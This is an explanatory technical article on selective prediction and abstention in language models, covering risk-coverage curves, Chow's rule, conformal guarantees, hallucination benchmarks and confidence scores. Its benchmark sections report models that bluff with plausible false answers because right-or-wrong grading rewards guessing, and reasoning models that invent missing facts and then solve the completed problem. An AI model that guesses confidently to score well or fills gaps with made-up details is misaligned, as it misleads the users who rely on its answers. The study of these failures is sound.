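# Selective prediction, abstention and conformal guarantees for language models

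## Answering, declining and the trade between coverage and error

Selective prediction makes a machine-learning system more reliable by letting it decline inputs it would probably get wrong. The first papers on it, from the 1950s, dealt with character recognition. When it is applied to question answering with a large language model, the system sometimes replies "I don't know". Language models need this option because they produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so the wording of an answer gives readers little help in telling them apart.

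Abstention is the decision to give no answer. A system that abstains on every question makes no mistakes but is useless, so designers must decide how many answers to give up for how much accuracy. They also need a confidence score that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Related methods, including conformal prediction, use labelled examples to put a statistical bound on the errors that remain.

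### Why a system might decline

A model may lack the knowledge needed to answer a question. Asked for the population of a small town in 1950, it may give a plausible but wrong number, even though the correct one is in a census table. A question may also be unanswerable as posed, such as "How old is the mayor?" when no town is specified. Or the request may be unsafe, in which case a correct answer can do more harm than a wrong one.

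*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention in language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, formalises the grounds for abstaining. It scores each query for how far it can be answered at all, each answer for the model's confidence, and both for their fit with human values. The system abstains if any score is zero. The survey also warns that model confidence is a poor guide to whether a query has an answer or whether a system ought to answer it. For example, a model can be confident and correct about how to break into a neighbour's email account. Selective prediction therefore deals mainly with the model's own likely errors. It also has to handle unanswerable questions when they are mixed in with ordinary ones, but safety refusals have their own methods and tests.

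A model's likely errors have more than one source. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains the difference by where an input falls. An ambiguous input lies in a region where several labels are plausible, as when two dates for a battle both circulate. A novel input is one for which the training data contained little or nothing similar. The distinction matters because a score computed from the model's own probabilities reflects ambiguity fairly directly, but in a region without training data, nothing has made those probabilities match the facts.

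### Coverage, selective risk and joint error rate

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, set out the definitions that later papers took over. A selective predictor is a pair (f, g). The model f turns an input x into an answer f(x). The selection rule g looks at the input and returns 1 or 0:

(f, g)(x) = f(x) if g(x) = 1, and "don't know" if g(x) = 0.

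Usually g is a threshold on a confidence score. The system computes the score for its answer, answers if the score is at least θ, and abstains otherwise, so raising θ makes it more cautious. The definitions require each reply to be either an answer or an abstention, but real replies can fall in between, as in "I can't answer that, but I suppose it might be 1912", which Wen and colleagues count as partial abstention. The definitions also require a way to judge whether an answer is wrong, which is trivial with a fixed list of labels but not with free text.

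Three quantities describe how such a system performs:

- Coverage is the fraction of questions the system answers. In symbols it is φ = E[g(X)], the average of g over the questions that come in.
- Selective risk is the error rate among the questions answered. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, it is R = E[ℓ · g(X)] / φ.
- The joint error rate is the fraction of all questions, declined ones included, that the system answers wrongly. It is the numerator of the selective risk, E[ℓ · g(X)], and so equals R × φ.

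Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions with known right answers, runs the model on all of them, sorts the model's answers by confidence score and divides them into five bands of 200. The bands contain 2, 8, 20, 50 and 120 wrong answers, from most to least confident. The developer can set the threshold at the bottom of any band.

| Bands answered | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Selective risk | Joint error rate |
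|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top band only | 20% | 2 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Top two | 40% | 10 | 2.5% | 1% |
| Top three | 60% | 30 | 5% | 3% |
| Top four | 80% | 80 | 10% | 8% |
| All five | 100% | 200 | 20% | 20% |

A model that gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong can cut its error rate from 20% to 5% by declining to answer 400 of them. Those 400 include 170 questions it would have answered wrongly and 230 it would have answered correctly, so the system withholds more right answers than wrong ones. Two errors also remain in the top confidence band. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) stress both problems in *Calibrated Selective Classification* and add a third that error counts don't show. If a patient has a 30% chance of developing cancer, a prediction of "no cancer" will probably be correct and count as a success, but the doctor needed to know about the 30% risk.

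Selective risk and the joint error rate are easy to confuse, but they suit different readers. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which calls the joint error rate "generalized risk", gives the example of a patient whose prediction the system has already accepted. That patient wants the selective risk, which is the probability that the system is wrong given that it answered. An operator who expects 1,000 questions a day and wants to know how many wrong answers will go out wants the joint error rate. At 60% coverage, the example system has a selective risk of 5% and a joint error rate of 3%. The 3% is hard to interpret without the coverage, because a developer can make the joint error rate as low as they like just by having the system abstain more. Raising the threshold can never increase the joint error rate,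 but it can increase selective risk if the confidence score is so poor that the newly declined answers were more accurate than the ones that remain.

### The risk-coverage curve and the area under it

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. In the example, selective risk rises from 1% at 20% coverage to 20% at full coverage. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots the curve for a neural network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. The network mislabels about 29% of the photographs when it must label them all, and about 6% of those it labels when it can skip the half with the lowest confidence scores.

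The height of the curve at full coverage, where the system answers every question, depends only on the model. At lower coverage, its shape depends on how well the confidence score ranks the answers. A perfect score would rank every right answer above every wrong one, so the example system could answer 800 questions without error and the curve would stay at zero up to 80% coverage. If the score carried no information, the curve would be flat at 20%. Actual scores fall in between and can differ greatly on the same model. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) compared two scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was the highest probability in the network's output, and the second measured how much the output varied when the network was run many times with random parts switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was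 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

To compare methods with one number, researchers use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Geifman and colleagues compute it by averaging the selective risk over all the thresholds that the data allow, so lower is better. With only the five thresholds of the example, the average is (1 + 2.5 + 5 + 10 + 20) / 5 = 7.7%. A perfect ranking of the same 200 errors would give (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 20) / 5 = 4%. Geifman and colleagues call the difference, here 3.7 points, the excess AURC. They intended it to measure the quality of the ranking independently of the model's accuracy, but Traub and colleagues point to later work that found it still depends on accuracy.

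Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, describe AURC as the foremost measure for selective classifiers and show that it is an error rate that weights some errors more than others. How much more is disputed. In the example, a wrong answer in the top band raises the selective risk at all five thresholds, and raises it most where few questions have been accepted. In total, one error in the top band adds more than eleven times as much to AURC as one in the bottom band. Traub and colleagues call this an excessive weight on confident failures. They propose averaging the joint error rate instead, which lowers the ratio to five, because a top-band error counts once at each of the five thresholds and a bottom-band error counts at only one. When they ranked 13 confidence scores on six data sets, the change of measure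 altered the ranking substantially on five of them.

AURC gives heavy weight to errors among the most confident answers, which is a strong reason not to treat a small lead in AURC as proof that one score is better than another. This weighting may not always be a flaw, since a hospital that plans to run its system at 20% coverage has good reason to care about those errors. AURC is the expected selective risk when coverage is picked at random between 0 and 100%, so it also includes thresholds nobody would choose. It is useful for comparing methods, but a person about to deploy a system should look at the risk-coverage curve near the intended coverage.

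### Chow's rule

The curve sets out the options without choosing one. For that the designer needs some statement of what errors and abstentions cost, and C. K. Chow gave the classical treatment in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let a right answer cost nothing, a wrong answer 1 and an abstention d, with d between 0 and 1. Take a question x and write r(x) for the probability that the model's answer to it is wrong. Answering then costs

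1 × r(x) + 0 × (1 − r(x)) = r(x)

on average, and abstaining costs d for certain. Answering is cheaper exactly when r(x) < d. What the system does with one question has no effect on the cost of any other, so making this comparison question by question also gives the lowest total. That is Chow's rule: answer when the probability of error is below d and abstain when it is above. If the two are equal, either will do.

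Suppose the penalty for an abstention is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so d = 0.2. The error rates in the example's five bands are 1%, 4%, 10%, 25% and 60%. The first three are below 20%, so the system should answer those bands and decline the other two. It then makes 30 errors, at 1 each, and 400 abstentions, at 0.2 each, for a total penalty of 30 + 80 = 110. The total would be 200 if it answered everything or nothing, 130 if it answered only the first two bands, and 120 if it answered the first four.

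Chow's d limits the risk on each question, whereas a target for selective risk limits the average over all the questions answered. With four bands answered, the selective risk is 10%, well under 20%, but the system should still abstain on the fourth band. The 10% is an average over 800 questions, most of them easy. The fourth band alone has an error rate of 25%, so answering its questions has a higher expected loss than abstaining.

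Costs are also hard to estimate. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of assigning a cost to an autopilot handing control back to the driver. Many designers would rather set a target, such as answering as many questions as possible with a selective risk of at most 5%, or making as few errors as possible while answering at least 60%. El-Yaniv and Wiener report the argument that a fixed coverage suits cases where a human expert with limited time must handle the declined questions. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that specifying costs, a target risk or a target coverage leads to the same kind of strategy. The system ranks questions by their probability of error, answers those below a cut-off and declines those above it. Only the position of the cut-off differs. In the example, a target risk of 5%, a target coverage of 60% and any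 d between 0.10 and 0.25 all select the same three bands.

At the cut-off, the optimal strategy may have to choose at random which questions to answer. To reach a selective risk of exactly 7%, the example system should answer every question in the top three bands and each question in the fourth band with probability one third. That adds about 67 answers and 17 errors, for a total of 47 errors in 667 answers, or 7%. Each answer from the fourth band has a 25% chance of being wrong, but a user who takes 7% to be the chance of error for the answer on the screen will not suspect this.

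The proof by Franc and colleagues implies that a designer who works with a target for risk or coverage does not need true probabilities of error. Any score that puts the questions in the right order is enough, because the designer can set the cut-off from labelled data. A designer who applies Chow's rule with a given d does need accurate probabilities. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds* that Chow's rule stops being optimal once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. In the example, if the model's estimates put the error rate of the fourth band at 15% when it is really 25%, the rule with d = 0.2 accepts the band and the total loss rises from 110 to 120.

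Chow assumed that the designer knows all the relevant probabilities, and much of the later theory drops that assumption. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied learning from a finite number of training examples when at least one of the rules available to the learner is perfectly correct. Their strategy abstains whenever two rules that both fit the training data disagree about the new input. It never errs, and if the set of rules is finite, the fraction of inputs it declines shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. They proved that this guarantee does not extend to infinite sets in general, because on some distributions a learner that never errs must decline every input. Geifman and El-Yaniv allowed some errors and worked with deep networks that had already been trained. Their procedure searches for a threshold on the network's confidence score that keeps the selective risk below a chosen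 limit, with a stated probability of success. On ImageNet they could guarantee, with probability 99.9%, an error rate of 2% while answering almost 60% of the cases, where an error meant that the right label was missing from the network's five best guesses. Their experiments used images, but the procedure also suits language models well because it does not depend on the type of input and needs no access to the model's training.

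### From labelled examples to new questions

The developer in the example measured the 5% on 1,000 questions whose answers were already known, but users will send other questions. Nearly every guarantee in this field depends on two ideas that connect the known cases with the new ones.

A calibration set is a collection of labelled examples from which the developer computes a threshold. These examples are kept apart from training because a model tends to do better, and to give higher confidence scores, on examples it has trained on. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) describes using the calibration examples to measure how well the model predicts on data it did not learn from, then relying on an assumption about the data to extend that measurement to future cases.

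The assumption is exchangeability. The 1,000 calibration questions, with their right answers, and the next question a user sends are exchangeable if every order of these 1,001 cases was equally probable, so that nobody could tell from their content which one arrived last. *WATCH* (2025), a paper on monitoring AI systems in use, states this formally as a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy this. So do cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack, although they are not independent, since an ace dealt early makes a later ace less likely.

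The assumption turns a question about probability into one about counting, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains. If all orders of the 1,001 confidence scores are equally likely, the chance that a particular score belongs to the new question is the number of orders that put that score last, in the new question's position, divided by the total number of orders. This is 1,000! / 1,001!, or 1 in 1,001. Barring ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to hold any rank, and the chance that it is among the 600 highest is 600/1,001, just under 60%. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the scores are distributed or whether the model is any good.

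Even when questions are exchangeable, the error rate measured on a finite sample is partly luck. If a system makes 30 errors in 600 answers, another 1,000 questions from the same source could easily give a selective risk a point or two higher, so methods for certifying a threshold build in a margin. A more serious problem is that exchangeability depends on how the data arise, so a developer cannot secure it by improving the model. If the calibration questions come from a general-knowledge quiz and the users are nurses asking about drug doses, the order of the questions is no longer random, and the 5% error rate measured on the quiz is weak evidence about the error rate on doses. Users can also break the assumption without changing the subject, for instance by rewording a declined question until the system answers it.

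The word "coverage" has a different meaning in the conformal literature. A conformal method typically returns a set of candidate answers, and coverage is the probability that the set contains the true one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the standard guarantee and notes that it holds on average over both the data used to build the set and the new case. From here on, "set coverage" refers to the conformal quantity and "coverage" to the fraction of questions answered. A paper that reports "90% coverage" may mean that its system answered 90% of the questions or that 90% of its sets contained the right answer, and neither figure can be calculated from the other.

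## How well current models decline without outside help

A language model can abstain without a threshold or calibration set by replying "I don't know". Ordinary chatbots usually offer no other form of abstention. How often a model abstains this way depends largely on how its developers trained it, which depends partly on the tests they wanted it to pass.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

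In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations and trace them to two stages of training.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Pretrained models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. This is because the share of facts seen only once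 is a good estimate of the share never seen, and the model can only guess at those.

In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model to make it more useful and accurate. They could use this stage to teach it to admit ignorance, but most of the tests they use to compare models discourage that. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Even a guess at a birthday, with p = 1/365, scores higher on average than abstaining. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will tend to rank above the one that declines when unsure.

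OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Out of every 100 questions, the older o4-mini declined 1, answered 24 correctly and got 75 wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52, answered 22 correctly and got 26 wrong. A leaderboard based on accuracy puts o4-mini ahead by two points, even though it got 49 more questions wrong.

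The joint error rate fell from 75% to 26% between the two models, but selective risk fell only from 76% to 54%. The newer model declines far more often, but it is still wrong on more than half of the SimpleQA questions it answers. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues checked how common this kind of grading is in ten influential benchmarks. Most came from two public leaderboards, and they added SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. The grader is told to give 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user meaningfully.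 A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than one containing a falsehood.

Several of the benchmarks also use a language model as the grader, and such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers as right, which slightly increases the reward for bluffing. The survey covers only ten benchmarks, but developers publish results on them. It shows what the tests reward. Kalai and colleagues also claim that these rewards are a main reason why models guess, but they support this with an argument about incentives and do not retrain a model under different grading to check it.

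### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the marks and telling the model about the change. The instructions for each question would state a confidence target t, between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

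This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only above the target. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 0.75, apparently by mistake, since that is the penalty for a target of two thirds.) A target of 0 removes the penalty and restores ordinary grading.

The rule is equivalent to Chow's rule with d = 1 − t. Subtracting each score from 1 gives losses of 0 for a right answer, 1 for an abstention and 1/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Multiplying these losses by 1 − t leaves the best decision unchanged and gives 0, 1 − t and 1, which match Chow's losses of 0, d and 1. Answering when confidence is above t is therefore the same as answering when the probability of error is below d.

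The best policy depends on the target, as the system with 1,000 questions in five confidence bands shows. The table gives its total score for each choice of bands.

| Bands answered | Right | Wrong | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.8 (penalty 4) | t = 0.95 (penalty 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top band only | 198 | 2 | 198 | 196 | 190 | 160 |
| Top two | 390 | 10 | 390 | 380 | 350 | **200** |
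| Top three | 570 | 30 | 570 | 540 | **450** | 0 |
| Top four | 720 | 80 | 720 | **640** | 400 | −800 |
| All five | 800 | 200 | **800** | 600 | 0 | −3,000 |

Without a penalty, the system should answer everything. At t = 0.8, which corresponds to d = 0.2, it should answer the top three bands, the same result as under Chow's rule.

Under this rule, the older o4-mini outscores gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA only when the target t is below about 4%. At t = 0.5, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0, higher than both. Either model might have declined more often if the instructions had mentioned a penalty, so these scores may understate how well they could do.

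Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, used in India's engineering entrance exams and formerly in the American SAT. Unlike most earlier work on hallucination, Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in the instructions. If it is left unstated, the ranking of models depends on a number missing from their instructions, because the size of the penalty determines how much caution is rewarded. A stated target, t, lets one model adjust its caution and possibly come first at every level. It also allows a test that Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration, which varies t and checks whether the model's accuracy and error rate change as they should, without requiring the model to put a number on its confidence.

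They also want the targets added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. A separate hallucination test, however good, has little influence if doing well on it lowers a model's rank on the main leaderboards.

The right penalty for an error depends on the harm it would do, which differs between a pub quiz and a drug dose, so any fixed set of targets in the proposal will be somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues accept this but argue that an arbitrary target is still fair if everyone can see it. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining is too coarse. "Sometime in autumn" is a useful answer to the birthday question, though it is neither the exact date nor an abstention, and some wrong answers are much worse than others. The instruction also works only if the model has a reasonable estimate of p, as with Chow's rule.

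### Questions that have no answer

Somebody knows Kalai's birthday, but users also ask questions that nobody could answer as written. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight or explain that the dose depends on it.

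To measure how often models respond that way, they reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 17 in which at least some questions call for abstention. They made three more from well-known mathematics and science tests by deleting the background information and leaving only the final question. The 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions, some answerable and some not, and cover six situations:

- Answer unknown: no agreed answer exists, and further details would not help.
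- False premise: the question assumes something untrue.
- Stale: the answer may have changed since the model's training data ended.
- Subjective: the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- Underspecified context: the background supplied with the question lacks a necessary fact.
- Underspecified intent: it is unclear what the user is asking for.

The main measure is recall, the fraction of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, so a reply can count if it expresses uncertainty, points out a false premise or answers only part of the question. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 88% of a sample, so small gaps between models mean little.

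Models' recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Questions with unknown answers were the only kind the leading models handled well. A question about something nobody knows may be recognisable from its subject alone, but a missing dose or body weight becomes apparent only when the model checks what the answer requires.

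Larger models did no better, with average recall hardly changing among versions of Meta's Llama model with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, although such increases in size usually raise accuracy considerably. OpenAI's discussion of hallucination offers a possible reason. A small model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough. On this view, a model that knows more gets more answers right but also faces more borderline cases. The relation between accuracy and abstention also varied by dataset, with more accurate models abstaining more on mathematics problems with missing information but less on questions about events after their training data ended.

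Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of working before the final answer, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were made from. They tested two reasoning models, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on output from DeepSeek's R1 model and s1.1, which was made from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on and in which s1.1 answered more accurately than the model it came from. The reasoning models often invented information missing from a question and then solved the completed problem.

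A comparison of training stages in Tülu 3, a family of open models, gives some support to the argument about grading. Its developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. In the first two stages, the model learns from example replies and then from preferences between pairs of replies. These stages raised recall on most kinds of question, except those with underspecified context, where it dropped sharply in the first stage. In the last stage, the model receives a reward when an automatic check confirms that its answer is right or that it followed an instruction, and recall fell. "I don't know" normally receives no reward, so this stage amounts to training directly on right-or-wrong grading. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest the same cause as a hypothesis, but one family of models is too little evidence to settle the question.

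Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably help either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), its accuracy rose, but its recall stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar test.

The reasoning often contained signs of doubt that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain explicitly when it isn't. If so, part of the failure lies in how models use their uncertainty, and a method that reads the uncertainty directly could recover some of the missed abstentions. However, the written reasoning is a noisy measure of uncertainty. When the judge read the reasoning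 as well as the answer, it also counted more abstentions on questions the model should have answered, particularly for s1.1, whose training encourages it to keep doubting and rechecking its work.

Kirichenko and colleagues also raised recall by describing when to abstain in a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question. This did not significantly increase needless abstentions.

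All the models in these experiments date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The SimpleQA figures suggest that reasoning training does not necessarily make a model guess. Of two reasoning models, o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%. But SimpleQA tests whether a model declines when it lacks a fact, and a model could improve at that without getting better at noticing when a question leaves out necessary information, such as the dog's weight.

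### Questions the model should decline because it does not know

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 answerable questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health, law and software engineering. They used a language model to write the questions from academic and industry sources. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions score zero. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1, equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5, although a designer who worries about errors might well choose a higher target.

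When the AA-Omniscience test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a right one. Scores have risen a lot since. In Artificial Analysis' later *AA-Omniscience* results for the original test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Across 86 models, scores on the published and private questions were almost identical on average, so there is little sign that developers trained their models on the published ones.

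The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model answered wrongly, answered partially or declined. It shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, which is different from its selective risk.

One can be calculated from the other. Let a be the fraction of all questions answered correctly and h the hallucination rate. If partial answers are rare enough to ignore, then

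- the joint error rate is w = h × (1 − a),
- coverage is a + w, and
- selective risk is w / (a + w).

Suppose two models are each wrong in 20% of the answers they give, and the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers plus abstentions. The first model answers 50 of 100 questions, 40 correctly and 10 incorrectly, so its hallucination rate is 10/60, or 17%. The second answers 95, 76 correctly and 19 incorrectly, so its rate is 19/24, or 79%. The second rate is almost five times the first, even though an answer from either model is equally likely to be correct.

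The published results show the same effect in a milder form. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the revised test, 68%, and its score of 46 means it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. The table also includes the two models from the SimpleQA example and Gemini 4 Carbon, whose figures are calculated from its score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11%. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience use different questions, so only models on the same test can be compared.

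| Model | Test | Accuracy | Joint error rate | Coverage | Selective risk | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 99% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 48% | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 90% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 63% | 7% | 11% |

Fable's hallucination rate is about six times Carbon's, but its selective risk is three to four times as high. Fable is the most knowledgeable model on the test, and it fails to answer 32 of every 100 questions correctly. It gives a wrong answer to about 22 of those 32 and declines only about a third of them.

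A low hallucination rate can also come from a model that knows very little. On the original test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, which is tiny by current standards at about a billion parameters. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On the revised test, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. Its overall score is no higher than Fable's 46, which implies that it answers at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Of Google's two models, Argon thus gives fewer wrong answers than Carbon but also fewer right ones.

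The penalty for wrong answers affects the score as much as the choice of model does. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, Carbon scores 54 and Fable scores 46. With a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.9, Fable's score would drop to about −130 and Carbon's would be between 15 and 20. On questions as hard as these, a hospital that needed to be 90% sure of each answer would do better to use no model than to use Fable's answers unfiltered.

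Each model's result is a single point on a risk-coverage curve, determined by which questions the model declines on its own. An external filter that removed doubtful answers might make Fable's remaining answers as reliable as Carbon's. For Fable to match Carbon's coverage and selective risk, the filter would have to reject about 27 of the 90 answers Fable gives per 100 questions, and 17 or 18 of those rejected answers would have to be wrong. Rejecting 27 answers at random would remove only 6 or 7 wrong ones.

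## Scoring how likely an answer is to be right

A filter outside the model can pick out doubtful answers only if each answer comes with a confidence score. A good score should be calibrated and rank answers well. It is calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers scored at 80% are correct. It ranks well if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. A score can be calibrated without ranking well. If a system gives every answer a score of 80% and is right 80% of the time, its scores are perfectly calibrated but give no basis for declining one question rather than another.

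### Calibration and ranking

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group answers with similar scores, take the gap between the average score and the accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that ECE also depends on the model's accuracy. If every answer gets the same score q and the accuracy is a, the ECE is |a − q|. Two models that give every answer a score of 1, one with 90% accuracy and one with 60%, therefore have ECEs of 0.10 and 0.40, although neither model's scores help separate right answers from wrong ones. When Yang and colleagues compared models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, many apparent advantages in calibration shrank, and rankings often reversed.

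AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and an uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5. The system with 1,000 questions in five confidence bands has 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, which makes 160,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Each wrong answer in the bottom band scores below the 720 right answers in higher bands and ties with the 80 in its own, so it adds 720 + 40 = 760 to the total. The total over all 200 wrong answers is 135,600, so the AUROC is 135,600/160,000, or about 0.85.

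One score can rank answers better than another and still be worse calibrated. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports several scores for one model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. The average probability of the words in the answer had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36. A small classifier reading the model's internal state had an AUROC of 0.55 and an ECE of 0.10. The first score is better for filtering, which depends only on the order of the scores, even though its values are far too high. Replacing each score with the accuracy of labelled examples that have similar scores can repair calibration, but it cannot improve the ranking if the answers stay in the same order.

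The main kinds of score differ in the access to the model they need and in how much compute they use. The compute figures below are rough multiples of the compute needed for one plain answer. The multiples for P(True) and semantic entropy come from *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text.

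| Score | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the output tokens | 1× |
| P(True) | Probabilities of the output tokens | 2× |
| Stated confidence | Text only | 1× to 2× |
| Agreement among k samples | Text only | k× |
| Semantic entropy with 10 samples | Text only in its simpler form | 11×, plus comparisons of meaning |
| Probe | Hidden states and labelled examples | About 1× once trained |
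| Separate verifier | Text only if prompted, labelled examples if trained | At least one further call |

### Token probabilities and P(True)

A language model writes an answer one token at a time and assigns each token a probability given the text before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, which programs usually compute by adding logarithms. Multiplying the probabilities makes long answers look doubtful merely because they are long. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer scores 0.81 and a ten-token answer scores 0.35.

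Length normalisation averages the token log-probabilities instead of summing them, which brings both answers back to 0.9. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that length normalisation has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. Averaging can also hide a low probability on an important token. In a ten-token sentence where the year has a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.99, the normalised score is 0.88. Some developers therefore use the lowest token probability, here 0.3.

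Token probabilities also mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. A model that is sure of the capital of France may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Damani and colleagues observed that a reasoning model usually commits to an answer while reasoning, so the tokens in its final answer are highly probable whether the answer is right or wrong.

P(True) avoids the problem of wording by asking the model whether its own answer is true. After the model proposes an answer, it is given the question and that answer to judge, and the score is the probability it assigns to the reply "True". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced the method and found that it worked better when the model was first shown several of its own answers. They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that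 "I know" the answer, before proposing one. These predictions partly carried over to new tasks but were less well calibrated there.

P(True) is weak because the model judges its answer with the same knowledge it used to write it. A model that has learned a false date is likely to rate that date as correct. Results also vary widely. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports AUROCs for P(True) of 0.65 in one setting and 0.37 in another, where wrong answers tended to receive higher scores than correct ones.

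### Stated confidence

A developer can also ask the model for its confidence. The request fits in the same prompt as the question and works with any model that returns text. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes three formats. The model can give one number, list its two best answers with a probability for each, or divide 100% among all the candidates, including "none of the above". With a single number, the model may assess only its top answer, while the other formats make it assess at least one alternative.

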